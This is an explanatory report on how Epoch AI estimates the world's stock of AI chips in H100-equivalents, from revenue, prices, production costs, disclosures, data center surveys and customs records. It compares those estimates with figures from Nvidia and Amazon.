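# Epoch AI's estimates of the world's total AI computing power

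## What Epoch AI counts, and in what unit

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are data center processors specialized for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Nobody publishes a full count of these chips, and the companies that design them seldom say how many they sell. Nvidia has disclosed more than the rest, but only a few round totals for two generations of GPU. Other evidence is scattered across earnings reports, press coverage and analysts' notes, so the world's total AI computing power has to be estimated.

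Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, makes these estimates to track and forecast the progress of AI. Companies need computing power to run experiments, train models and serve users, so the number of chips affects how fast all three can grow. The world total also limits individual companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two together use a fifth of the world's AI computing power and that share grows by a third each year, it would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow little faster than chip production.

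Epoch AI has made two main attempts to estimate the world's total AI computing power. In February 2025 it published an analysis of Nvidia's chips alone. In January 2026 it launched a dataset, AI Chip Sales, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes as the most complete public picture to date. The dataset first covered chips from five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI later added a sixth, the Beijing company Cambricon.

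### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips alone would be misleading, because one model can have many times the computing power of another. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2024 Nvidia sold about 325,000 H20s, a much weakened GPU for the Chinese market, and about 201,000 B200s, the first of its new Blackwell generation. Together, the B200s had roughly ten times the computing power of the H20s.

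Epoch AI therefore adds up chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the Nvidia H100's peak of 1,979 trillion. ("Dense" excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.) The A100, the H100's predecessor, has a peak of 624 trillion, so one A100 counts as 624 / 1,979, or about 0.32 H100e. The table shows this conversion for one quarter's sales of each of four chips, from Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates.

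| Chip | Quarter | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Q2 2022 | 226,300 | 71,400 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H20 | Q1 2024 | 139,100 | 20,800 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia B200 | Q4 2024 | 201,200 | 508,300 | 2.53 |
| Google TPU v7 | Q3 2025 | 51,300 | 119,500 | 2.33 |

One million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, but each counts as only 0.26 H100e, so together they add less than 30,000 H100e to the world total.

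Epoch AI chose the H100 as its unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a number of familiar chips is easier to grasp than a number of operations per second. It compares chips by their speed in 8-bit operations, which work on numbers eight binary digits long, because it believes that AI companies now use them widely for inference (running a trained model) and that the major labs also use them for training. Using 16-bit operations instead would usually make little difference. A chip's peak speed roughly doubles when the length of the numbers halves, so the ratio between two chips stays about the same. Epoch AI applies the same rule to Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has no public 8-bit figure, by assuming twice the 16-bit one.

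Chips with the same theoretical peak figure can perform quite differently, most clearly when their memory differs. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but both count as one H100e. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200 and costs more, but both count as 2.53 H100e. Epoch AI also names memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory) and software stability as sources of error. It considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Inference often depends more on memory, and Epoch AI published a separate index for it in November 2026.

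### Chips delivered, running, owned and used

The headline total covers chips that have been delivered. Epoch AI tries to count a chip once it is ready for its buyer to install, whether or not it is already running in a data center, but the evidence does not always allow this. For TPUs, for example, the estimates reflect what Google's supplier Broadcom has produced.

Fewer chips are running than have been sold, and the number running is much less certain. By the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e had been sold. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. Nobody outside the industry knows the typical delay. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave gave its installation time as about three months, and by the end of that year as a few weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale well before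 a cloud company receives the chips, for instance when it sells to a server manufacturer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. With a two-quarter delay, about 40% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 would not yet have been in operation.

Epoch AI keeps a separate dataset on who owns the chips. By its count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter.

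Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most of the leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, meaning that Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the true value is in that range. The central estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.58 million H100e, although its parent company owned roughly 5 million. The central estimates for the five labs in the dataset (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100e.

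A single GPU can therefore appear three times in Epoch AI's data, under Nvidia for sales, Microsoft for ownership and OpenAI for use. Adding these figures together would count the same chip more than once.

### The size of the stock

The *stock* is the computing power of all chips delivered up to a given date. *Quarterly sales* are the computing power of the chips delivered in one quarter, which is what the stock gains before retirements. Either quantity can have a *doubling time*, the number of months it takes to double at a steady rate:

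doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where g is the growth factor per year. Take an invented stock of 10 million H100e, and let sales be 2 million in each of the next four quarters. The stock reaches 18 million, so g is 1.8 and the doubling time is about 14 months. Quarterly sales, meanwhile, have not grown at all and have no doubling time. A statement that AI computing power "doubles every so many months" means little until one knows which of the two it describes.

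Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired. This probably matters little, because a chip typically lasts three to six years and most of the stock is new. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that more than 10 million were sold that year. The omission would be a serious flaw if the market were growing slowly.

At the January 2026 launch, Epoch AI put the total at more than 15 million H100e. The later figure of about 20 million is higher mainly because it covers all of 2025, whereas the Nvidia and Google data behind the first figure stopped around the end of October. Revisions also moved the total up and down. In late January, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the TPUs' computing power by 36%, and in March it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

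The 20 million H100e measure computing power but are easy to confuse with a count of chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the five original designers had also shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. The two numbers match only because weaker and stronger chips happen to balance out. Nvidia accounts for about half of the chips but over 66% of the computing power.

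The stock has grown a good deal since the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of the institute's work on the subject, gives Broadcom's TPU shipments for the third quarter of 2026 as 2 million H100e, a tenth of the world's total at the end of 2025. The index dates the latest update of the sales data to November 24, 2026.

Estimates of the stock's power draw differ mostly in what they include. They start from a chip's thermal design power, roughly the most electricity it can draw for a sustained period, which is 700 watts for an H100 and 1,200 for a B200. Multiplying this by the number of chips gave over 10 gigawatts at the January 2026 launch, which Epoch AI compared to twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, networking and cooling also take power, and according to the documentation of the sales data, a whole facility needs roughly twice the chips' rated power. In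 a separate analysis, Epoch AI multiplied the rated power by 2.5 and estimated about 30 gigawatts for all chips sold through 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. With a factor of two, the same chips would need about 24 gigawatts. Both are capacity figures that assume every chip sold is running at full power at the same time, so actual consumption is lower.

### What the count leaves out

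The data start in 2022 for chips designed by Nvidia and in 2024 for those designed by Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Google, the dataset's overview gives 2023 as the first year, but the January 2026 table has entries from the last quarter of 2022. Those entries total only about 14,000 H100e, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the totals.

Epoch AI's data for the other designers starts late. Epoch AI does not correct for this, reasoning that these companies made up less than 10% of production as of early 2024 and presumably less before. This seems right for the total stock of computing power, but it does not hold for quarterly sales. In Epoch AI's January 2026 table, AMD, Amazon and Huawei account for about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Part of the rise in quarterly sales between 2023 and 2024 therefore comes from new companies entering the data.

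Several families of AI chip are missing altogether. Epoch AI thinks that together they probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, which would be about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Its reasons vary from company to company:

- Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but most of them are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power.
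- Microsoft has put its Maia chips to some use, and little public information exists about how many.
- Intel missed a sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi chips in 2024. It then aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3s in 2025, each about equal to an H100 on paper. Even if it had succeeded, which Epoch AI doubts after a $361 million write-off of inventory, they would have added little more than 1% to the stock.
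- Groq told investors to expect $500 million in revenue for 2025. Cerebras has a large contract with OpenAI, but there is little information on its shipments.

Epoch AI also excludes gaming GPUs, although some people use them for small-scale AI work. They suit large AI workloads poorly, and Nvidia earns close to 90% of its revenue from data centers. The dataset also omits some chips from the families it covers. Epoch AI treats sales of Nvidia's lower-grade L40 as zero, and in February 2026 it was still leaving out Amazon's new Trainium3 for lack of evidence.

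Epoch AI based the 10% ceiling more on judgment than on calculation. It used research into individual companies, which it calls "relatively limited and shallow in most cases", and estimates of who buys the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that go into AI chips. It also argued that a company selling on AMD's scale would attract more notice. That argument is reasonable for any single rival but weaker for a number of smaller programs growing at once, particularly at companies such as Meta and Microsoft, which build chips for their own use and have no chip sales to report.

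## Estimates from revenue, prices and production costs

Epoch AI derives most of its world total from chip sales, which it estimates by dividing the revenue from an AI chip by the chip's average selling price. A company that earns $1 billion from a chip with an average price of $25,000 has sold 40,000 of them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the institute uses versions of this calculation for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Cambricon, but relies mainly on disclosures and analysts' counts for Amazon and Huawei. The inputs are hard to obtain because companies seldom report revenue for a single chip and almost never publish prices.

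### Nvidia's revenue and prices

Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and splits it into compute and networking. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025 (February 2024 to January 2025), up from $38.9 billion the year before. It includes some software and cloud services, but these brought in about $2 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of compute revenue comes from hardware. Epoch AI mostly ignores networking revenue, which comes from sales of the cables and switches that connect the chips.

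Epoch AI then divides compute revenue among chip models. Nvidia does not consistently publish this breakdown, but its earnings commentary includes many of the details. Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell GPUs for the quarter that ended in January 2025, and said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data center compute revenue in the following quarter. China's share of sales, about 13% in 2024, indicates how much revenue came from the H20. Where Nvidia gives no breakdown, Epoch AI groups similar chips together, such as the H100 and H200.

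Prices are less certain. In March 2024 CNBC wrote that analysts generally put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. That September the Financial Times quoted an estimate of $20,000 to $23,000, after recent price cuts. The calculation needs Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU shipped, but some reports give the price of a GPU alone and others give a GPU's share of the price of a whole server. By one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server sold for 38% more than its GPUs would have cost separately. But other companies assemble most of the servers, and some of the extra parts count as networking revenue, so Epoch AI thinks the average premium is much lower and widens its price ranges to allow for it.

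Epoch AI uses a single price range for the H100 and H200, which is $25,000 to $32,000 per chip in 2024. The range is higher for 2023 ($27,000 to $35,000), when the chips were reportedly scarce, and lower for 2025 ($22,000 to $30,000). Nvidia sells most Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72, and analysts' estimates of rack prices run from about $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, including networking equipment. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, which it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range, and $38,000 to $49,000 for its successor, the B300.

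### One quarter worked through

The $11 billion of Blackwell revenue is a convenient example because nearly all of it came from one group of chips, the B200 and the less common B100. If 97% of it came from hardware, the middle of Epoch AI's range, that leaves $10.67 billion to divide by the price of a B200.

The result is a count for Nvidia's fiscal quarter, the 13 weeks that ended on January 26, 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* presents figures by calendar quarter, so the institute converts the count by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. Because five-sevenths of the 13 weeks fell in 2024, it assigns that share of the chips to the last quarter of 2024 and the rest to the first quarter of 2025. It then multiplies the number of B200s by 2.53 to convert it to H100e.

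| | At $42,000 each | At $37,200 each | At $33,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200s sold in the fiscal quarter | 254,000 | 287,000 | 323,000 |
| B200s assigned to Q4 2024 | 181,000 | 205,000 | 231,000 |
| H100e in Q4 2024 | 458,000 | 518,000 | 584,000 |

This is close to the estimate in Epoch AI's January 2026 table, which is 201,200 B200s for the quarter, with a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000. The top of that interval is 37% above the bottom. The price range alone produces a 27% spread, so it accounts for most of the uncertainty.

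The assumption of constant sales also adds a small error. Blackwell production was growing quickly, so Nvidia probably shipped more than two-sevenths of these chips in January. The error moves some chips from one quarter to the next but does not change the total.

Epoch AI obtains its intervals from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for every uncertain input (the price, the hardware share, the split between models) from that input's plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median of the results becomes the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles become the ends of the 90% interval. Prices follow a log-normal distribution, in which a price is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor. Most intervals in the dataset span a factor of about two from bottom to top, so the ones for Nvidia are fairly narrow by comparison.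 The intervals reflect only the uncertainty that Epoch AI has put into the input ranges, so running the simulation more times will not correct for a range that is in the wrong place.

### Comparison with Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals that can be used to test the method. He said that, excluding China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. Each Blackwell GPU contains two dies (pieces of silicon) in a single package, and small print on Huang's slide shows that the 6 million counted each die as a GPU. By the usual definition, which Epoch AI follows, Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs.

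| Through October 2025, outside China | Huang | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, as a number of chips | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The estimated total number of chips is very close, partly because the undercount of Blackwell GPUs offsets the overcount of Hoppers. The errors offset each other less in computing power, because each missing Blackwell removes 2.53 H100e from the total and each extra Hopper adds only one.

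Rounding does not explain the Blackwell gap. Epoch AI's 2.54 million GPUs would contain about 5.1 million dies, which rounds to 5 million, not 6 million, and Epoch AI notes that the head of a public company would be more likely to round sales down than up. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Its Blackwell prices may also be too high, either in general or because it priced every chip as part of a GB200 or GB300 system (which combines Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia CPUs), when some customers bought cheaper versions.

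An error in how revenue was split between Hopper and Blackwell could explain only part of the gap. At Epoch AI's prices, moving roughly $8 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would lower the Hopper count to 4 million but raise the Blackwell count only to about 2.7 million. Lower Blackwell prices could explain the rest. If the split was right, Nvidia would have sold 3 million Blackwell GPUs at an average price of about $33,000. That is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200 and below its range for the B300. It is not implausible, though, because the lowest rack estimate, from the bank HSBC, comes to $36,000 per GPU before any deduction for networking.

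The intervals also look too narrow here. The upper ends of the 90% intervals for quarterly Blackwell sales in the January 2026 table add up to 2.97 million, slightly less than Huang's figure. Sales at the upper end in every quarter would be very unlikely if the errors were independent, but the errors are probably correlated, because a price estimate that is too high in one quarter is likely to be too high in the next.

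The closer match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI took Huang's count into account when it set its prices. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found a bug in January 2026 that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug lowered the prices and raised the estimated number of Hopper GPUs above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly. After both changes, the cumulative total had barely changed.

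Huang also said that those 4 million Hopper GPUs brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion, which at $25,000 each would mean about 5 million chips, 1 million more than Huang's count. Epoch AI therefore could not match both of Huang's numbers, and its prices bring its estimate closer to his chip count than to his revenue figure. Some of the extra revenue may have come from servers, or from the L40, whose sales the model implicitly counts as Hopper. But one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, far less than the difference of about $26 billion.

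Epoch AI describes no similar adjustment to its Blackwell prices, so the 15% shortfall is probably a better measure of the method's accuracy without such an adjustment. That accuracy is respectable for an estimate based on press reports of prices.

A comparison for the H20 has the same weakness. The January 2026 table lists about 963,000 H20s sold in 2024, close to the roughly 1 million that Reuters attributed to analysts. But Epoch AI used the same Reuters report to choose its price range for the H20.

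### Google's TPUs

Google does not publish the number of TPUs it buys, and its accounts contain no chip sales because it has used most of the chips itself or rented them out. The accounts of its supplier, Broadcom, are more useful. Google designs the TPU's overall architecture, and Broadcom turns it into a physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC. To estimate the number of TPUs, Epoch AI estimates how much Google pays Broadcom in total and divides that by an estimate of the price per chip.

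Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors in fiscal 2024. It has said that custom chips make up about 65 to 70% of this revenue and networking the rest, which implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion from custom chips. Besides Google, Broadcom's main customer for custom chips that year was Meta, which spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Meta disclosed the figure because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

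There is less evidence for the fiscal 2025 figure. Broadcom's AI revenue rose to $20 billion, including an estimated $13 billion from custom chips. Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion of this to Google, for three reasons. Google's capital spending grew by about 75%, and applying the same growth to its TPU spending gives $12 billion to $13 billion. Assuming that Google accounted for 90% of the custom chips gives about $12 billion. Analysts' estimates ranged from $11 billion to $13 billion.

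Since neither company publishes a price for TPUs, Epoch AI works upward from the cost of making one. It adds up the logic die, the high-bandwidth memory, the advanced packaging that joins them, and smaller items such as power delivery, assembly and testing. For the TPU v7 this comes to between $4,600 and $5,500. Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs, then gives the price:

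price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

If a v7 costs $5,000 to make and Broadcom's margin is 60%, Google pays $5,000 / 0.4, or $12,500, and a billion dollars buys 80,000 chips. With a margin of 50%, a billion dollars would buy 100,000 chips at $10,000 each. With a margin of 65%, it would buy 70,000 at about $14,300 each.

The range of 50 to 65% reflects mixed evidence. In early 2024 Tan suggested that custom chips could earn margins similar to Broadcom's overall margin, then around 75%. During 2025 the company indicated that custom chips had lower margins than its other products, and the bank UBS estimated their margin at 55%. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion that the margin was only 45 to 50%.

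Epoch AI estimates a median price of about $12,000 for the TPU v7. The Information reported the same figure and one analyst estimated $13,000, but a semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000. At that price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips. The firm's estimates for three earlier TPUs were all close to Epoch AI's, so its lower figure is hard to dismiss.

The weakest input is the mix of TPU versions. Google has said little about how many of each version it buys, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. The table shows what a billion dollars buys at Epoch AI's median prices.

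| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

A billion dollars spent on the v6e buys a third fewer chips than the same amount spent on the v5e, but three times the computing power. The estimate of total computing power therefore depends heavily on when production moved from the v5e to the v6e. In January 2026, on experts' advice, Epoch AI changed its assumptions so that new versions replace old ones more quickly, and it also somewhat lowered the margins it assumed for Broadcom. This revision raised its estimate of the TPUs' computing power by 36%, but its estimate of their number by only about 5%.

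With the new assumptions, the model gives about 2.35 million TPUs from January to the beginning of November 2025, nearly nine-tenths of them v6e. The estimates are most uncertain for a version that has just entered production. For the v7 in the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's 90% interval is 24,000 to 78,000 chips.

### TPUs in 2026

The most recent TPU estimate is much larger. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, put Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, 65% more than in the quarter before. The total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips are also more powerful. This averages 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly more than a v7, which fits the report in CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the next TPU, the v8i.

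Almost all the growth since a year earlier is in the power of each chip. The January 2026 table lists about 781,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2025, nearly the same number, with a combined computing power of 0.8 million H100e. An error in the mix of TPU versions would therefore distort this growth rate far more than an error in the number of chips.

The market has also changed since Epoch AI built its model, which treated Google as the only buyer of TPUs. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE reported that Broadcom had named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion TPU order. By September 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom was increasing shipments of v7 TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta.

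This makes both the revenue from TPUs and their price harder to estimate. The revenue estimate now has to include Anthropic's purchases and exclude a growing amount for OpenAI's and Meta's chips, and TPUs' share is less certain than when Google made up about 90% of the business. As for price, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that Google would sell outside customers whole systems. A system's price covers more than its chips, so dividing system revenue by the price of a bare TPU would overestimate the number of chips.

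Epoch AI said in its notes on the dataset that once outside customers began buying TPUs, it would base its cost figures on the average price across all customers. It has not explained how it would count the chips, and as of July 2026 its published method still assumed that Google owned all the TPUs in the data. The November estimate covers all of Broadcom's TPU shipments, so it depends more than the 2025 figures do on how Broadcom's revenue divides among its customers.

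### AMD and Cambricon

Like Nvidia, AMD sells its AI chips to many customers, but it reports revenue from these chips, called Instinct, combined with revenue from its server CPUs. The only firm full-year figure is AMD's statement that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. AMD also said that revenue from its MI300 chips passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year, which helps Epoch AI divide the total among the quarters. Using a price of $10,000 to $15,000 for the main model, the MI300X, Epoch AI estimates that AMD sold about 325,000 of them in 2024, or 430,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI had to estimate Instinct's share of data center revenue from AMD's comments on new products, weak demand and export controls. It thinks the share fell from about half at the end of 2024 to about 30% in the second quarter of 2025 and then recovered, but its estimates of Instinct revenue in the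 third quarter range from $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion. An error in the share would change the estimated number of chips by the same proportion.

Cambricon's 2025 annual report gives the number of chips it sold, 117,436 across all product lines, so Epoch AI doesn't need to assume a price for the AI chips to count them. It only subtracts the small chips that Cambricon sells for use outside data centers. It estimates their price at about 471 yuan from the 2024 figures and divides their 2025 revenue of 3.39 million yuan by that price, which gives about 7,200 chips. That leaves roughly 110,000 of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip. Even a large error in the estimated price would barely change this number, because the small chips are a minor part of the total. Dividing the revenue from AI chips by the number sold gives an average price of about 58,800 yuan ($8,500), just below the market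 price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan reported in the press in September 2025. The chip's computing power is less certain than the number sold, because Epoch AI takes its 8-bit speed from a press article.

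## Estimates from disclosures, data centers, analysts and customs records

Epoch AI's revenue method does not work for Amazon, which uses its Trainium chips itself or rents them out and gives no quarterly breakdown of the revenue. Epoch AI therefore used data centers to make its first estimate for the Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip in 2025.

### Amazon's Trainium2

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, January 2026) estimates the total number of Trainium2 chips from two sites that Amazon had built for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison County, Mississippi. Satellite images and statements from Amazon suggested that the sites together had about 750,000 Trainium2s in June 2025. Amazon had also said that New Carlisle alone would have a million by the end of the year. Adding about 300,000 for Mississippi gives 1.3 million. The paper judges that the two sites held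 about half of all Trainium2s, which implies a total of 2.6 million. Its final estimate is 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

On February 5 Amazon reported "1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI treats this as the number delivered by the end of 2025, give or take about 10%. The figure is ambiguous because "landed" could mean delivered or running, Amazon said "over" 1.4 million on its earnings call, and the count probably dates from February, not December. These differences are far too small to explain the gap.

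Both January assumptions were wrong. For New Carlisle, You and colleagues had relied on Amazon's target of a million chips, although Amazon had confirmed only "nearly" 500,000 in October. They reasoned that Amazon had very likely bought the full million, even if it had not yet installed them all. But 1.3 million chips for the two sites would have been over 90% of all Trainium2s. Epoch AI now estimates that New Carlisle had about 714,000 in late December and Mississippi about 320,000, or 1.03 million together.

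Assuming that the two sites held half of the chips was the larger mistake. They held 1.03 million, which is 74% of Amazon's figure. Correcting only the number of chips on site would have lowered the estimate from 2.6 million to 2.1 million, still almost 50% too high.

Some of the evidence available in January already pointed to a higher share. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2s grew by 150% in the third quarter of 2025, as New Carlisle came online. If revenue grew in proportion to the number of chips, the capacity added that quarter made up 60% of the rental fleet, and New Carlisle kept growing afterwards. Production forecasts also pointed to a lower total. In early 2025 Morgan Stanley had forecast 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s for the year, and a chart from SemiAnalysis implied that production in 2024 was about a quarter of that in 2025. Together these give 1.4 to 1.75 million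 for the two years. You and colleagues thought Morgan Stanley's forecast was too low, apparently because the two data centers alone seemed to hold 1.3 million chips.

Epoch AI has since rebuilt the calculation. It now assumes that the two sites hold 70 to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and that Anthropic uses 60 to 90% of all Trainium2s. This gives a total of 1.9 million Trainium2s, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is near the bottom of this interval, and Epoch AI already knew that figure when it revised the model. The dataset now relies mainly on Amazon's figure.

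The effect on the world total was small. The 1.1 million excess chips, at 0.67 H100e each, came to about 0.74 million H100e, less than 5% of the more than 15 million that Epoch AI announced in January. A similar percentage error for Nvidia would have changed the total far more. Epoch AI has less confidence in its Trainium estimates than in any of its others.

The timing of Amazon's deliveries is still unclear. Epoch AI assigns about 300,000 Trainium2s to 2024, 450,000 to the first half of 2025 and 650,000 to the second half. The total by mid-2025 is 750,000, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for the two data centers at that time. That would leave none for Amazon's own services or for Anthropic's earlier capacity, so either the sites had fewer chips or Amazon had received more by then.

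Estimates of the number of Amazon's older chips, the Trainium1 and Inferentia, range from 200,000 to 1 million for 2024. This uncertainty matters less because each chip has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power, so even a million of them would add about 0.2 million H100e.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines counts from analysts, news outlets and the US government. Most of these sources put 2024 shipments of the Ascend 910B at 400,000 to 450,000, but the Financial Times reported 200,000. For 2025, the sources disagree about both the total and the split between the 910B and the newer 910C, which has more than twice the computing power. The table converts their counts to H100e using the ratios implied by Epoch AI's own estimate, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

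| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Both | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – | 230,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

Epoch AI keeps its estimate close to SemiAnalysis's because SemiAnalysis specializes in semiconductors and its estimate is much more detailed than the others. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips that Huawei could make entirely within China. Until the US tightened export controls, Huawei relied on logic dies from TSMC and on imported high-bandwidth memory.

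These are sensible reasons for the central estimate, but they do not justify the narrow interval around it. Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, and Bernstein's count falls below it. The interval allows for some uncertainty about the chips themselves. Published 16-bit speeds for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant, and those for the 910C are 780 or 800 trillion. But the choice between SemiAnalysis and Bernstein changes the result by about 170,000 H100e, which is the interval's full width.

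### The data center survey

Epoch AI also surveys AI data centers. According to its *AI data centers*, the survey covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites, in September 2026. By December 3 Epoch AI had raised the estimate to 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The survey is only partly independent of the sales data, which limits its value as a check on them.

Epoch AI finds the sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It then estimates how much power the computing equipment at each site can draw, often from the cooling equipment outside. A statistical model uses the type and size of the cooling units and the number of fans to estimate how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the power that computers draw turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power they use. Epoch AI can often make another estimate from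 permits for backup generators.

The cooling model has performed well so far. Its estimates were between 77% and 118% of Epoch AI's other estimates of power at the same sites, where those existed, although Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. The model's estimates can be far off when someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

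The next step is to convert power into a number of chips:

number of chips = computing equipment's power / (rated power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers processors, memory, networking and other equipment, and is about 1.74 for Nvidia's Blackwell racks. A hypothetical site whose equipment can draw 100 megawatts would have about 48,000 chips, or 121,000 H100e, if it used B200s, which are rated at 1,200 watts. That is almost 50% more computing power than if it used H100s, which are rated at 700 watts. With the same overhead, it would have about 82,000 of those, or 82,000 H100e.

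Companies sometimes reveal which chips a site uses. In most cases, Epoch AI has to infer this from what the site's owner was buying a quarter earlier, using ownership estimates that *AI Chip Owners* bases on the sales data. If the sales data assign too few B200s to a given quarter, the survey could repeat the error. The power estimates do not depend on the sales data in this way.

The coverage figure depends even more directly on the sales data, because Epoch AI uses the sales total as the denominator. An underestimate of sales would make the survey look more complete than it is. The survey can still help rule out a large overestimate. If the true total were half of Epoch AI's figure, the same sites would hold 92% of the world's AI computing power, which is hard to believe because the survey mostly omits sites that opened before 2024 and probably misses many under 100 megawatts. The survey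 can't rule out a true total twice Epoch AI's figure, in which case the sites would hold 23%.

Coverage is also uneven, with most of the sites in the United States. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the cooling model does not work for them. Computing capacity in China is even harder to estimate. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on computing capacity through July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because of limited coverage and the secrecy around China's computing infrastructure.

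### Customs records

In October 2026 Epoch AI released a dataset that combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic chip production. Epoch AI uses it to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

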